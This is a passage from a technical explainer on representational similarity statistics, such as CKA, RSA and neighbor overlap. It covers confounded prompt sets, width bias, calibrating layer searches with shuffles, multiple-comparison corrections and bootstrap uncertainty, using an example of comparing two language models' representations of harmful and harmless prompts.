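In *Decoding Alignment without Encoding Alignment*, Bertram and colleagues changed the internal organization of networks and computed the scores. They trained 20 small digit classifiers normally and 20 with an extra penalty that pushed each neuron to specialize in one digit.

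| | Normal training | Specialized neurons |
|---|---|---|
| RSA with normally trained networks | 0.958 | 0.961 |
| CKA with normally trained networks | 0.976 | 0.976 |
| Similarity in how the neurons are organized | 0.958 | 0.502 |
| Accuracy on heavily blurred digits | 31.8% | 28.2% |

The organization score compares neurons by which images they respond to, and it fell by almost half while RSA and CKA stayed the same. The evidence for a difference in behavior is much weaker. The gap on blurred digits was statistically significant only when averaged over the three heaviest levels of blur, not at any single level. The penalty also changed several things at once, including how sharply neurons responded and how they were connected. The experiment is good evidence that RSA and CKA can miss a change in organization, but it provides little evidence about how often such a change affects behavior.

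### How topic alone could give Models A and B a score of 0.93

Suppose that 256 of the analyst's 512 prompts are harmful requests about weapons, drugs and hacking, and the other 256 are harmless requests about cooking, travel and homework. Almost any competent language model will represent these topics differently. Suppose that in both models one direction separating the two halves carries 27% of the variance, and that the rest is spread evenly over 100 directions that have nothing in common between the models. Ignoring chance correlations again, linear CKA is

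$$\frac{0.27^2}{0.27^2 + 0.73^2/100} \approx 0.93.$$

This is the score the analyst found, and B could reach it without any refusal training. Every harmful prompt is about one group of topics and every harmless prompt is about the other, so the analyst can't use these prompts to distinguish a shared representation of topic from one of harm.

### Choosing inputs that separate rival features

The best remedy is to collect inputs in which the rival features vary independently, as shape and texture did with the coconut and the candle. For A and B, the analyst would add harmless questions about dangerous topics, such as how pharmacies store morphine, and harmful questions about ordinary topics, such as how to hide an allergen in a guest's food. A set of 512 prompts could include 128 of each kind: harmful questions on dangerous topics, harmful questions on ordinary topics, harmless questions on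 dangerous topics, and harmless questions on ordinary topics. The analyst could then build one RDM from harm and another from topic to see which better matches each model.

This removes the correlation between harm and topic, but not correlations between harm and features the analyst hasn't considered. Balancing prompt length as well would leave 64 prompts for each of eight combinations, and ten two-valued features would have more combinations (1,024) than there are prompts. Dujmović and colleagues therefore recommend comparing systems on a wider variety of datasets and, like Avitan and Golan, on inputs for which rival models make different predictions. Balancing can also remove a correlation that exists in actual use. If harmful requests are nearly always about a few topics, a balanced set gives too much weight to rare combinations, and agreement on it may be a poor estimate of agreement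 in use.

### Restricting the inputs to one category

Balancing alone may not lower the score, because both models can still separate drugs from cooking. The analyst can remove this topic difference by computing the score within a single topic.

A 2026 competition run by Re-Align, a workshop series on representational alignment, showed how far CKA can fall within one category. Entrants had to choose 1,000 images on which about 141 vision models would disagree as much as possible. The winning entry, described in Re-Align's *Maximizing Representational Divergence via Semantic Restriction*, used only images of dogs and their wild relatives. The reasoning splits a layer's activations into $X = M + W$, where each row of $M$ is the average for that image's category and $W$ is the difference from that average. If the images come from widely separated categories, such as dogs, cars and furniture,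 $M$ dominates the similarity matrix, and any two good classifiers will agree about it. If all the images come from one category, every row of $M$ is the same, so centering turns $M$ into zeros and CKA depends only on $W$.

The mean CKA across pairs of models was about 0.45. The entrants started with 6,250 dog images and used 25 models to search for the combination with the lowest CKA, so we can't tell how much of the result came from the restriction to dogs and how much from the search. A related paper, *Dogs aren't Cars*, describes the restriction as removing the categorical signal entirely, which seems too strong, because the candidate images came from 118 breeds and seven wild species, and many of the models had learned to tell these apart. The paper does convincingly distinguish agreement about categories from agreement about individual images. It also reports that the models with the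 lowest capacity agreed most closely on other images, perhaps because they could represent little beyond the categories.

For A and B, the analyst could compare 256 prompts about drugs, half harmful and half harmless. Topic could no longer produce most of the score, but the difference between harmful and harmless requests would remain. Using only harmful prompts would remove that difference, which would be a mistake if the claim is that both models distinguish harmful requests from harmless ones, but would suit a claim about which harmful requests each model refuses. Comparing only prompts about drugs can't detect that one model refuses far more requests about weapons than the other.

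### Subtracting the similarity of the inputs

When new inputs are hard to collect, the analyst can try to correct the score statistically. Cui, Kumar and colleagues (2022), in *Deconfounded Representation Similarity for Comparison of Neural Networks*, begin from the fact that similar inputs tend to have similar representations in the early layers of almost any network. They compute a similarity matrix $K_0$ from the inputs themselves, for example from the pixels of the images, and subtract as much of it as they can from each layer's similarity matrix $K$:

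$$K' = K - \hat{\alpha} K_0, \qquad \hat{\alpha} = \frac{\langle K_0, K\rangle}{\langle K_0, K_0\rangle}$$

The angle brackets mean that we multiply two matrices entry by entry and add up the results, so $\hat{\alpha}$ is the slope of an ordinary regression. We then adjust the two corrected matrices slightly to make them valid similarity matrices again, and the CKA between them is the deconfounded score.

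One demonstration compared the first layers of two networks with weights scrambled by random noise. Their raw CKA on 20 images was 0.99, higher than the 0.95 between a trained network and its fine-tuned copy. After the correction, the fine-tuned pair scored higher than the scrambled pair, 0.72 to 0.43, as one would expect.

The correction worked best in early layers. Cui and colleagues tested whether it could distinguish 50 pairs of networks trained on different image collections from pairs that included scrambled networks. In the fourth of eight blocks of layers, corrected CKA identified all 50 pairs, while raw CKA identified none or 28% of them, depending on the type of scrambling. From the fifth block on, neither version identified more than 4%. The correction also barely improved predictions of behavior. Across 50 image classifiers, the rank correlation between similarity and differences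 in accuracy on corrupted images rose from 0.139 to 0.145.

Subtraction removes only the part of the layer's similarities that is linearly related to $K_0$. It can also remove similarity that the analyst wants to keep. If A and B both recognize harm partly from particular words, subtracting the overlap in wording removes some of the shared mechanism along with the confound. In the original 512 prompts, where harm and topic coincide completely, subtracting topic would also subtract harm. Cui and colleagues also tried subtracting the previous layer's similarity matrix instead of the inputs'. This helped identify related networks in deeper layers, but they warn that it discards everything the earlier layers computed and eventually makes the score useless for comparing what networks do.

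### Scoring only the directions that matter for the task

The last remedy addresses features that are important but small. The analyst can compare only the directions that affect the output, instead of whole layers. Lampinen and colleagues' network had two output neurons, so at most two directions in its last hidden layer could influence its answers. Suppose we keep only those two, one for each feature, and rescale them to vary equally. Two networks that had learned both tasks would then have a CKA of 1, while a network that had learned both and one that had learned only the easy task would have a CKA of $1/\sqrt{2}$, or 0.71. The earlier calculation with whole layers gave 0.98 and 0.97.

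Rescaling every direction in the layer would not have the same effect. Many directions contain only noise, as Lampinen and colleagues point out, and giving them equal weight would introduce a new bias. The analyst has to know which directions matter, and the middle of a large language model has no short list of output weights that would identify them. For refusal, the analyst could estimate a direction in each model from some of the prompts and compare the models on the rest. With one direction per model, however, linear CKA is just the squared correlation between two refusal scores. It then reflects little of the rest of the layer, and because the correlation is squared, it can be 1 even if the models make opposite decisions.

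Choosing directions from the measured prompts can also discard the features that matter most under a distribution shift. If none of the 512 prompts disguises a request as fiction, a direction that detects fictional framing will seem irrelevant to refusal, and the analyst will drop it. A and B could then have a perfect score on the remaining directions and still respond differently when someone asks for the same information as part of a story.

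## Choosing layers and correcting for the search

All these scores also depend on which layers the analyst compares. For Models A and B, 0.93 is the highest of 576 scores, one for each pair of layers. To interpret it, we need to know how high the best score would be if the two models were unrelated.

### Four ways to choose layers

The early layers of a language model mostly represent the words of the prompt, so two models can match closely there even if they diverge later. A match near the layers that determine whether a model refuses is more relevant to a claim about refusals. Analysts usually choose layers in one of four ways.

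- They fix the layers in advance, for example the last layer of each model or the layer halfway through. This involves no search, but it can miss a close match elsewhere.
- They match layers by relative depth, so that layer 6 of 24 goes with layer 12 of 48. For A and B this gives 24 scores, which the analyst can report in full. It assumes that both models do similar work at similar depths. Kornblith and colleagues' layer-matching test supports this for networks with the same architecture, but it is less certain for others.
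- They choose the best pair on some of the inputs and report its score on the rest.
- They compare every pair and report the highest score. This is common because nobody knows beforehand where two models will be most alike.

The highest score can support the claim that some layer of A resembles some layer of B, but it can't show that the resemblance is in a layer that matters for refusals. The score is also biased upward. *Revisiting the Platonic Representation Hypothesis* (Gröger, Wen and Brbić, 2026) traces this bias to width (the number of neurons per layer) and depth (the number of layers).

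### Why wide layers look similar by chance

If every activation in A and B were an independent random number from a normal distribution with mean 0 and variance 1, the two models would have nothing in common. With 512 prompts and 4,096 neurons, their linear CKA would still be about 0.89.

To see why, let $n$ be the number of prompts and $d$ the number of neurons. Each diagonal entry of the similarity matrix $XX^\top$ is the inner product of a prompt's vector with itself. This is a sum of $d$ squared numbers, so it is close to $d$. Each off-diagonal entry is a sum of $d$ products that are as often negative as positive. Its average is zero, and its average square is $d$. The sum of all squared entries is therefore about

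$$n d^2 + n(n-1)d \approx nd(n+d),$$

and the same holds for $YY^\top$. Now multiply the two matrices entry by entry and add up the results. The $n$ diagonal entries contribute about $d^2$ each, while the off-diagonal products cancel on average. Dividing by the lengths of the two matrices gives

$$\mathrm{CKA} \approx \frac{nd^2}{nd(n+d)} = \frac{d}{n+d}.$$

Centering barely changes this when $n$ is large. For A and B, the chance level is 4,096/4,608, or 0.89. The entire score comes from the diagonal, where each prompt is similar to itself in both models. With 40,960 prompts instead of 512, it would fall to 0.09.

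Real activations usually have a lower chance level, because they vary mostly along a limited number of directions. *From Plato to Aristotle* gives an exact formula for the average CKA when one model's inputs are in random order:

$$\frac{\sqrt{d_A d_B}}{n-1}$$

Here $d_A$ and $d_B$ are the participation ratios of the two layers, the estimate of effective dimension also used in Davari and colleagues' formula for outliers. The table shows the results for 512 prompts, assuming both layers have the same participation ratio. The last column shows 0.93 rescaled so that the chance level becomes 0 and a perfect score stays at 1.

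| Participation ratio | Chance level of CKA | 0.93 after rescaling |
|---|---|---|
| 25 | 0.05 | 0.93 |
| 100 | 0.20 | 0.91 |
| 300 | 0.59 | 0.83 |
| 454 (independent Gaussian activations) | 0.89 | 0.37 |

Width also inflates the score when two layers have something in common. Gröger and colleagues consider layers in which each prompt's vector combines a random part shared by both models with a random part specific to each model. If the CKA would be $c$ with unlimited prompts, the calculation above gives about $(d+nc)/(d+n)$ with $n$ prompts. A true CKA of 0.25 between A and B would appear as 0.92. As the layers get wider with the number of prompts fixed, the measured score approaches 1 for any positive $c$.

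The same effect appeared in two families of trained vision models. The models within each family differed only in width and processed the same 1,024 images. The score that pairs of layers could reach by chance rose with the layers' combined width (correlation 0.88).

Nearest-neighbor overlap and RSA mostly avoid the problem, but Procrustes similarity rises with width, as CKA does. The expected overlap between two random sets of $k$ nearest neighbors among $n$ prompts is $k/(n-1)$, however wide the layers are. For ten neighbors and 512 prompts, that is about 0.02. RSA stays near zero for unrelated layers because it correlates only the off-diagonal entries of the two dissimilarity matrices.

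### Why searching more layers raises the highest score

If all 576 pairs of layers were unrelated and the analyst tested each at the 5% level, about 29 would appear significant on average. Reporting only the best pair would hide the other 575 attempts.

Gröger and colleagues derive a limit on this effect. Suppose the chance scores have mean $\mu$, and large upward deviations are at least as rare as in a normal distribution with standard deviation $\sigma$. Then the expected maximum over $M$ pairs is at most

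$$\mu + 3\sigma\sqrt{\ln M}.$$

The limit grows slowly. Going from 24 to 96 layers in each model multiplies the number of pairs by 16 but the last term by only 1.2. Neighboring layers also tend to be similar, so 576 pairs amount to fewer than 576 independent attempts.

For independent Gaussian activations, the search barely raises the score. With 512 prompts and 4,096 neurons, the standard deviation of a chance score is only about 0.0003, so the best of 576 pairs would exceed the average by about 0.001, and nearly all of the 0.89 comes from width. But in a real model, layers differ in effective dimension and therefore in chance level. If most pairs have a chance level of 0.05 and one has 0.60, a search through two unrelated models will select that pair.

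### Calibrating the highest score

These effects depend on the particular models and inputs, so Gröger and colleagues estimate them by shuffling instead of using a formula. Shuffling the order of one model's inputs destroys any correspondence between the two models but leaves the geometry of every layer unchanged. The procedure for A and B is as follows.

1. Compute CKA for all 576 pairs of layers and record the highest score, $s = 0.93$.
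2. Put B's 512 prompts in a random order. Use the same order at every layer of B, and leave A unchanged.
3. Recompute all 576 scores with the prompts mismatched and record the highest.
4. Repeat steps 2 and 3 at least 200 times. These maxima form the null distribution.
5. Sort the shuffled maxima together with the real one and find the 95% threshold, $\tau$. With 200 shuffles there are 201 values, and $\tau$ is the 191st from the bottom.
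6. Compute the calibrated score, and set it to zero if it is negative:

$$\frac{s-\tau}{1-\tau}$$

The analyst should also report a p-value, which is one plus the number of shuffled maxima at or above $s$, divided by one plus the number of shuffles. With 200 shuffles, the p-value can't be lower than 1/201, or about 0.005.

Using the same shuffled order at every layer preserves the relationships among B's layers. If layers 12 and 13 are nearly identical, their chance scores should rise and fall together, but separate shuffles would treat them as independent attempts.

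The statistic computed after shuffling also has to be the one the analyst reports. We can see why in simulations with unrelated models of 2 to 128 layers, which had eight neurons per input, the same ratio as in A and B. The highest raw CKA rose with the number of layers. Calibrating each pair of layers separately and then taking the maximum did not remove the rise, but calibrating the maximum did.

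The calculation is fast because shuffling only reorders the rows and columns of similarity matrices that the analyst has already computed. Gröger and colleagues report about 20 milliseconds per pair of layers for 200 shuffles on an older graphics card, which would be about 12 seconds for 576 pairs.

### What the calibrated score means for Models A and B

If the activations behaved like independent Gaussian numbers, $\tau$ would be about 0.89, and the calibrated score would be $(0.93-0.89)/(1-0.89)$, or about 0.37 using the unrounded $\tau$. In this idealized case, 0.37 is also the CKA that unlimited prompts would give. With real activations, the score could be any value in the last column of the earlier table, or lower, so the analyst has to run the shuffles.

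A positive calibrated score is evidence only against the hypothesis that A's representation of a prompt carries no information about B's. Almost any shared feature is enough to reject that hypothesis. In the earlier example where harm and topic coincided, a shared topic direction alone gave a CKA of 0.93. Chance level was about 0.025, so the calibrated score would still be about 0.93.

The analyst can make the test more demanding by restricting the shuffles. Gröger and colleagues recommend this for grouped inputs, which are not interchangeable. For example, if the prompts were 64 requests in eight phrasings each, the analyst could shuffle the 64 groups as blocks. Shuffling prompts only within each topic would test whether A and B share any structure beyond topic. In the example, the shuffled scores would then be about as high as the real one, so the calibrated score would be close to zero.

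Even this version doesn't test how either model uses its layers. For example, the copy of A retrained to comply with harmful requests would still have a CKA of 1 after calibration.

### Debiased CKA

The width effect comes from the diagonal of the similarity matrices, so another remedy is debiased CKA, which sets the diagonal entries to zero and adjusts the centering accordingly. Kornblith and colleagues included this correction in an updated version of their paper, but many later studies still used the ordinary score.

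Murphy, Zylberberg and Fyshe (2024), in *Correcting Biased Centered Kernel Alignment Measures in Biological and Artificial Neural Networks*, showed that ordinary CKA can be high even for unrelated data. They compared a random matrix of 1,024 inputs and 1,024 neurons with other random matrices that had between 10 and 250,000 neurons. An approximation they cite for layers of unequal width puts the chance level of ordinary CKA at 0.07 for the narrowest matrix and 0.71 for the widest. Debiased CKA stayed near zero for every comparison.

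They then compared two image classifiers with brain recordings from people looking at pictures of objects. With functional MRI data for 720 images, ordinary CKA was only slightly higher when the images were in the correct order than when they were shuffled. With magnetoencephalography, which measures magnetic fields outside the head, ordinary CKA was the same for correctly ordered and shuffled images. For both types of recording, it rose through the layers of the classifiers even with shuffled data, so an analyst looking for the most brain-like layer could have picked one because of its dimensions. Debiased CKA was about zero for shuffled data. It also recovered a pattern from earlier studies, in which early visual areas match early layers and later areas match later ones. However, it detected no similarity in the magnetoencephalography data, perhaps because they were too noisy.

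Gröger and colleagues found that calibrated and debiased CKA nearly coincide for single pairs of layers. Debiasing does not correct for a search, but it makes the effect of the search easy to estimate. Under random shuffling, debiased CKA averages zero, and *From Plato to Aristotle* gives its standard deviation as

$$\sqrt{\frac{2}{n(n-3)}}.$$

With 512 prompts, the standard deviation is 0.003, so the best of 576 independent scores would be roughly three standard deviations above zero, or about 0.01. With 20 prompts, the standard deviation is 0.08, and the best of 576 could easily be 0.24.

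The correction is imperfect. *Centered Kernel Distance* (2026) notes that CKA has no unbiased estimator. CKA is a ratio, and unbiased estimates of the quantities in a ratio don't generally give an unbiased estimate of the ratio. "Debiased" is therefore a more accurate name than "unbiased", though both are used.

### Do capable models converge on one representation?

These corrections have changed the debate over the Platonic Representation Hypothesis, which Huh and colleagues proposed in 2024. The hypothesis is that increasingly capable models converge on a shared statistical model of reality, whether they learn from text or images. Part of the evidence was that more capable language models had representations more similar to those of vision models.

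Gröger and colleagues repeated the test with 12 language models and 17 vision models, which make 204 pairs. The vision models processed 1,024 images from Wikipedia, and the language models processed the images' captions. For each pair of models, they took the highest score over all layers, then correlated these scores with the language models' capability.

| Measure | Correlation with capability, raw | After calibration |
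|---|---|---|
| Linear CKA | 0.86 | 0.45 |
| Debiased CKA | 0.65 | −0.01 |
| Procrustes (48 pairs) | 0.89 | 0.39 |
| Overlap of 10 nearest neighbors | 0.85 | 0.84 |

They concluded that models converge on which inputs are neighbors, but not on the overall geometry. They named this the Aristotelian Representation Hypothesis. All 204 pairs were still more similar than chance, even by CKA, but the evidence that similarity grows with capability was weaker.

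*What Converges in the Platonic Representation Hypothesis?* (You, Jang and colleagues, September 2026) then challenged the contrast between local and global structure. It pointed out that neighbor overlap and CKA differ in two ways. Neighbor overlap is local and ignores exact distances, while CKA is global and depends on them. To separate these differences, the paper introduced a global measure that also ignores exact distances. The measure counts the links shared by two models' minimum spanning trees, each of which is the shortest set of links that connects all the inputs.

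Using the same 204 pairs and calibration, they found that tree overlap also increased with capability. They then gave a shared link less weight the more its length differed between the two models. At a moderately strict setting, where a 10% difference in length reduces a link's weight to 0.39, neighbor overlap kept 39% of its original value and tree overlap 35%. As the penalty became stricter, overlap increased less with capability. You and colleagues concluded that models converge on which inputs are related, both locally and globally, but much less on the distances between them.

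*From Plato to Aristotle*, published in October, disputes how much global structure the trees capture. A minimum spanning tree always links each input to its nearest neighbor, and these links made up about 88% of the links that the vision and language models shared. The models shared more of the other links than expected by chance, but these showed no established trend with model size.

Its objection to calibrating the maximum matters more for anyone comparing models of different sizes. The threshold $\tau$ depends on the layer pair with the highest chance level, which may not be the best-matching pair. Suppose a small model has a best score of 0.40 and a highest chance level of 0.10, while a larger model has a best score of 0.45 and a highest chance level of 0.30. If the threshold is the highest chance level, the calibrated scores are 0.33 and 0.21. The score then falls with model size instead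 of rising, even if the best-matching layers have the same chance level in both models.

This happened in real model families. The table shows, for each family, the rank correlation between linear CKA and language-model size, averaged over the vision models.

| Family | Raw maximum | Calibrated maximum |
|---|---|---|
| BLOOMZ | 0.89 | −0.02 |
| LLaMA-1 | 0.68 | −0.85 |
| OpenLLaMA | 0.88 | 0.18 |
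| Pythia | 0.93 | 0.89 |

With a fixed middle or final layer, the calibrated trend kept its sign in all four families. For debiased CKA, calibration changed the trend by at most 0.06. This is hard to reconcile with the drop from 0.65 to −0.01 that Gröger and colleagues found, though they measured the trend across families instead of within them. The LLaMA-1 and OpenLLaMA results come from only three model sizes each, too few for statistical significance. Clipping extreme activations first also changed the BLOOMZ trend at a fixed middle layer from −1.00 to 0.70.

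The calibrated maximum is a valid test of whether two models have any relationship, but it ranks models poorly when their layers differ in effective dimension. Whether overall geometry converges remains an open question.

The evidence that vision and language models share neighbors depends on the number of inputs. Koepke, Zverev and colleagues (2026), in *Back into Plato's Cave*, found that a vision model and a language model shared 13.5% of their ten nearest neighbors among 1,024 inputs, but only 0.8% among 15 million. Pairs of vision models and pairs of language models kept an overlap of 35% to 62% in the same kind of test. When the researchers counted the nearest 1% of inputs instead of the nearest ten, the overlap between vision and language models stayed stable. They seem to agree on broad groupings but not on fine distinctions. Recent language models also did not continue the original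 trend when the researchers measured capability with tests of reasoning and knowledge.

*Platonic Representations under Lossy Observations* (2026) argues that a raw score mixes agreement about the scene with a language model's sensitivity to the details of a particular caption. Correcting for that sensitivity changed the ranking of models on two datasets.

The comparison of A and B is also coarse, because ten neighbors out of 512 prompts are the nearest 2%. Two models might both place a request about explosives near other requests about explosives but differ in which of those requests are closest to it. These finer distinctions matter if one model refuses only some of the requests.

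### Choosing on one set and reporting on another

Splitting the data is often simpler than calibrating a search. The analyst can choose the best pair of layers on 256 prompts and report its CKA on the other 256. The second half played no part in the choice, so the search does not bias the reported score upward. The width effect remains and gets worse with fewer prompts. In the Gaussian case, the chance level rises from 0.89 with 512 prompts to 0.94 with 256. The analyst should therefore use debiased CKA on the second half or calibrate the chosen pair with shuffles.

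The same problem arises with probes, because an analyst can train one at every layer and report the most accurate one. Jeon, Cho and Suh (2026), in *Controlled Evaluation of EEG Foundation Models*, measured the effect in networks that process electrical recordings from the scalp. They chose a layer using validation data, separate from the training and test data, and compared its test score with the best test score of any layer. Choosing on the test data inflated the score by 0.034 on average and by as much as 0.191, on a scale where 1 is perfect. In 9 of 36 combinations of model and task, it also reversed the conclusion about whether the best layer outperformed the output layer.

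The inflation can be much smaller. *Character Information in Language Models* (2026) compared 12 layers per model and found average differences of 0.001 to 0.019, depending on the task. An analyst can only measure the inflation by holding data back, which also removes it.

Cross-validation makes better use of a small dataset by dividing it into parts and holding each out in turn. In *Probing and Steering for Safety-Relevant Behaviours in Large Language Models* (2026), the researchers chose among 32 layers by cross-validation within the training data, then tested the probes on separate datasets. *Code Correctness Is Linearly Decodable from LLM Hidden States Before Generation* (2026) describes a nested version, which repeats the choice of layer inside each of 50 random splits of the data. Layer 30 was chosen in 16 splits and layer 29 in 13, with the rest spread over other layers. Because the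 choice varied so much, it does not show that the model evaluates its code at layer 30 in particular.

The rule applies to everything the analyst tries, including the similarity measure, the token position and the set of prompts. Trying three measures, two token positions and four sets of prompts turns 576 comparisons into 13,824, of which about 691 would pass a 5% test by chance. The analyst should make all of these choices using the first part of the data. If the analyst changes the layer after seeing the result on the second part, the second part has become part of the search, and the final score has to be computed on new prompts. Related prompts, such as paraphrases of one request, have to stay on the same side of the split.

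### Correcting for the number of comparisons

An analyst who wants to report many comparisons instead of choosing one needs to correct the p-values. One common method is a family-wise correction, which limits the chance of even one false positive to, say, 5%. Another is a false-discovery correction, which limits the expected share of false positives among the significant results.

Suppose the analyst compares A with five models and gets a calibrated p-value for each. Holm's method, a family-wise correction, starts from the smallest p-value, compares each one with 5% divided by the number of comparisons left to test, and stops at the first that exceeds its threshold. The Benjamini–Hochberg method, which controls the false discovery rate, sets each threshold at 5% times the p-value's rank, divided by the total number of comparisons. It finds the largest p-value that is no higher than its threshold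 and counts that one and all smaller ones as significant.

| Model compared with A | p-value | Holm threshold | Benjamini–Hochberg threshold |
|---|---|---|---|
| B | 0.004 | 0.010 | 0.010 |
| C | 0.015 | 0.0125 | 0.020 |
| D | 0.028 | 0.0167 | 0.030 |
| E | 0.045 | 0.025 | 0.040 |
| F | 0.200 | 0.050 | 0.050 |

Without a correction, B, C, D and E would all pass. With Benjamini–Hochberg, B, C and D pass, and with Holm only B does. Gröger and colleagues used Benjamini–Hochberg across their 204 pairs of models, which suits a survey where a few errors would not change the overall conclusion. The analyst could also use it to draw up a shortlist of models for behavioral testing. Holm's method is safer when even one false positive would be a serious problem.

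The analyst needs neither method across the 576 pairs of layers after comparing the best real score with the best score from each shuffle, because that comparison is already a family-wise correction. It also accounts for the similarity between neighboring layers, and it needs far fewer shuffles than a Bonferroni correction. Dividing 5% by 576 gives a threshold of about 0.00009, which would take at least 11,519 shuffles to reach.

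## Estimating uncertainty across inputs and models

Even after all of these corrections, a score can depend on the prompts and models the analyst happened to use. Other prompts from the same source would give a different CKA, and so would another training run of B. To estimate how much the score would vary, the analyst first has to know how many independent observations there are.

### Why 512 prompts are not 130,816 observations

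An RDM for 512 prompts has 512 × 511 / 2 = 130,816 distinct entries. These entries are not independent, because each prompt contributes to 511 of them, and one unusual prompt can change all 511 together. A p-value for the correlation between two RDMs is therefore invalid if it treats the entries as 130,816 independent observations.

Treating the entries of an RDM as independent can make a p-value far too small. Suppose that in each of two models, five prompts are all at distance 1 from one another, and a sixth is at distance 4 from each of them. Each RDM then has 15 entries, of which five are 4s and ten are 1s. If the same prompt is the odd one out in both models, the RDMs are identical and their correlation is 1. If the entries were independent, there would be 3,003 ways to place the five 4s, and the p-value would be about 0.0003. But the 4s must all involve the same prompt, which leaves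 only six possible arrangements, so two unrelated models would match one time in six and the correct p-value is about 0.17.

Treating RDM entries as independent can be just as serious an error with 512 prompts. Suppose half the variance in each RDM arises because some prompts are generally farther from the rest. Correlations between unrelated RDMs then have a standard deviation of about 0.022, eight times what it would be if the entries were independent. A correlation of 0.02 is therefore less than one standard deviation from zero, but a test that assumes independence would give it a p-value below one in a trillion.

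Debiased CKA avoids this problem because its centering removes each prompt's average. But the precision of a score well above chance still depends mainly on the number of prompts. Doubling the prompts quadruples the pairs but cuts the standard error by only about 30%. *A Python Toolbox for Representational Similarity Analysis* (van den Bosch, Golan and colleagues, 2025) describes "whitened" correlations, which weight the distances to compensate for the dependence between them, but the number of prompts still limits precision.

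### Which prompts and models a conclusion covers

Neuroscientists have developed methods for estimating this uncertainty because they usually want to draw conclusions about people and images beyond those in the experiment. *Statistical inference on representational geometries* (Schütt, Kipnis and colleagues, 2023) distinguishes the populations a conclusion might apply to. The same approach can be used for neural networks by treating training runs or models as the subjects and prompts as the experimental conditions.

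| The conclusion should hold for | In a brain study | For neural networks |
|---|---|---|
| New measurements | The same people and images, recorded again | The same models and prompts, run again |
| New subjects | Other people, same images | Other training runs or models, same prompts |
| New conditions | The same people, other images | The same models, other prompts |
| New subjects and conditions | Other people and images | Other models and prompts |

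Sometimes a study already includes every case its claim covers. Schütt and colleagues give the example of a study of finger movements that included all five fingers. Similarly, models A and B are fixed if the claim concerns only those two. A claim that models trained like B resemble A requires several training runs, and a claim about how CKA relates to refusals requires many models.

Ignoring the choice of inputs can greatly increase the rate of false positives. Schütt and colleagues simulated two candidate models that matched the brain equally well over 1,000 stimuli, then drew a small subset of stimuli for each experiment. Tests that allowed only for differences between subjects found a difference between the models in up to 60% of experiments, instead of the intended 5%. The error rate rose with the number of subjects, because more subjects made it easier to detect chance differences caused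 by the choice of stimuli. Running ten copies of B on the same 512 prompts would create the same false confidence.

### Resampling the prompts

The bootstrap repeatedly draws new samples from the data to estimate how much a score would vary.

1. Choose the pair of layers on separate prompts, so that the search does not affect the result.
2. Draw 512 prompts at random from the 512, putting each one back before drawing the next. On average, about 324 different prompts appear, some of them more than once.
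3. Recompute the score using the same draw for both models. Leave out pairs in which a prompt meets its own copy.
4. Repeat 1,000 times. The standard deviation of the scores estimates the standard error.

Step 3 excludes pairs made of two copies of the same prompt because their distance is zero in every model, so including them would make any two models look more alike. About 1 in 512 pairs are of this kind here, but with ten prompts about 1 in 10 would be. Debiased CKA needs the same exclusion, since repeated prompts bring back the self-similarities that the debiasing removed.

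If the 512 prompts are 64 requests with eight phrasings each, the analyst should draw each request with all eight of its phrasings, as in the block shuffles used for calibration. Drawing phrasings separately could make the standard error too small by a factor of up to √8, or about 2.8.

The bootstrap is most useful for comparing scores because, as Schütt and colleagues told a reviewer, scoring above zero is easy. A better test would be whether model A resembles model B more than it resembles model C. The analyst can compute both scores on every bootstrap draw and see how much their difference varies.

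### Resampling prompts and models together

If the conclusion should hold for new models as well as new prompts, the variance of the score has three parts:

$$\sigma^2_{\text{both}} \approx \sigma^2_{\text{model}} + \sigma^2_{\text{prompt}} + \sigma^2_{\text{rest}}$$

In brain data, the last part includes measurement noise, but in networks it is mostly interaction between training runs and prompts, meaning that a particular run matches A unusually well on particular prompts.

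The obvious method is to draw models and prompts at random at the same time, but Schütt and colleagues showed that this counts the last part three times. Resampling only the models already includes it once, and so does resampling only the prompts. Their correction combines all three bootstraps:

$$\hat\sigma^2 = 2\left(\hat\sigma^2_{\text{model}} + \hat\sigma^2_{\text{prompt}}\right) - \hat\sigma^2_{\text{both}}$$

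Suppose the true variance is 7, with 1 from models, 4 from prompts and 2 from the rest. Bootstrapping over models alone gives 1 + 2 = 3, and bootstrapping over prompts alone gives 4 + 2 = 6. Bootstrapping over both counts the rest three times, which gives 1 + 4 + 3 × 2 = 11. The corrected estimate is 2 × (3 + 6) − 11 = 7, which equals the true variance.

The bootstrap is unreliable with few models. With five training runs, an uncorrected bootstrap over runs underestimates the variance by a fifth on average. If all five runs have positive scores, every resampled average is also positive, so a test based on their percentiles gives a significant result at any threshold, even though five scores with random signs would all be positive one time in 32. Schütt and colleagues recommend a t-test for small numbers of subjects.

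They tested the corrected method on artificial brain scans generated from AlexNet, an image classifier from 2012. Each simulation generated data from one layer, and they checked whether the analysis could identify that layer. With at least 20 simulated subjects and 40 images, the estimated variance was about right, and a wrong layer performed significantly better than the true one in only 0.3% of simulations. The estimates were also reliable on resampled recordings from mouse visual cortex. The resampled human brain scans came from only five people, so the researchers could test the bootstrap over images but not over subjects.

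This is strong evidence for the method in neuroscience, but the simulated subjects were different samples of units from one trained network. The method's performance on separately trained networks is less certain, and few analysts could afford to train a large language model 20 times.

### Testing fitted comparisons on new prompts and new models

Comparisons with adjustable weights can overfit to the models as well as the prompts. Schütt and colleagues therefore fit the weights on some subjects and some stimuli, then test them on other subjects' responses to other stimuli. With five training runs of B, an analyst could fit a map on three runs and 400 prompts and test it on the other two runs and the other 112 prompts.

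Cross-validating in this way leaves out many distances. If the analyst divides 512 prompts into five test sets, only about a fifth of the pairs fall within a single set and count toward the score. The score therefore depends on how the prompts are divided. Schütt and colleagues recommend two random divisions for each bootstrap sample, which is enough to estimate this extra variance and subtract it.

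### What a noise ceiling measures

Even a perfect model of the brain could not match everyone's RDM exactly, because recordings are noisy and people differ. A noise ceiling estimates the best score a model could achieve. Its upper bound comes from correlating each subject's RDM with the average of all subjects' normalized RDMs. This overestimates the ceiling because the average includes that subject's own noise. The lower bound uses the same calculation but leaves the subject out of the average. If five subjects' RDMs all correlate at 0.8 with one another, the bounds are 0.87 and 0.92. As the number of subjects grows, both would approach √0.8, or about 0.89.

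Similarity between training runs can serve as a baseline for comparing networks. Suppose A and B have a CKA of 0.93. If separate runs of B's training procedure have a CKA of 0.94 with one another, A resembles B almost as closely as another run would. If those runs have a CKA of 0.99, A is clearly less similar to B than another run would be. An analyst with only one run of B could use the method in *Geometric Stability* (2026), which compares RDMs from separate groups of neurons in the same layer. This shows whether the geometry is consistent across the layer's neurons, but not whether another training run would reproduce it.

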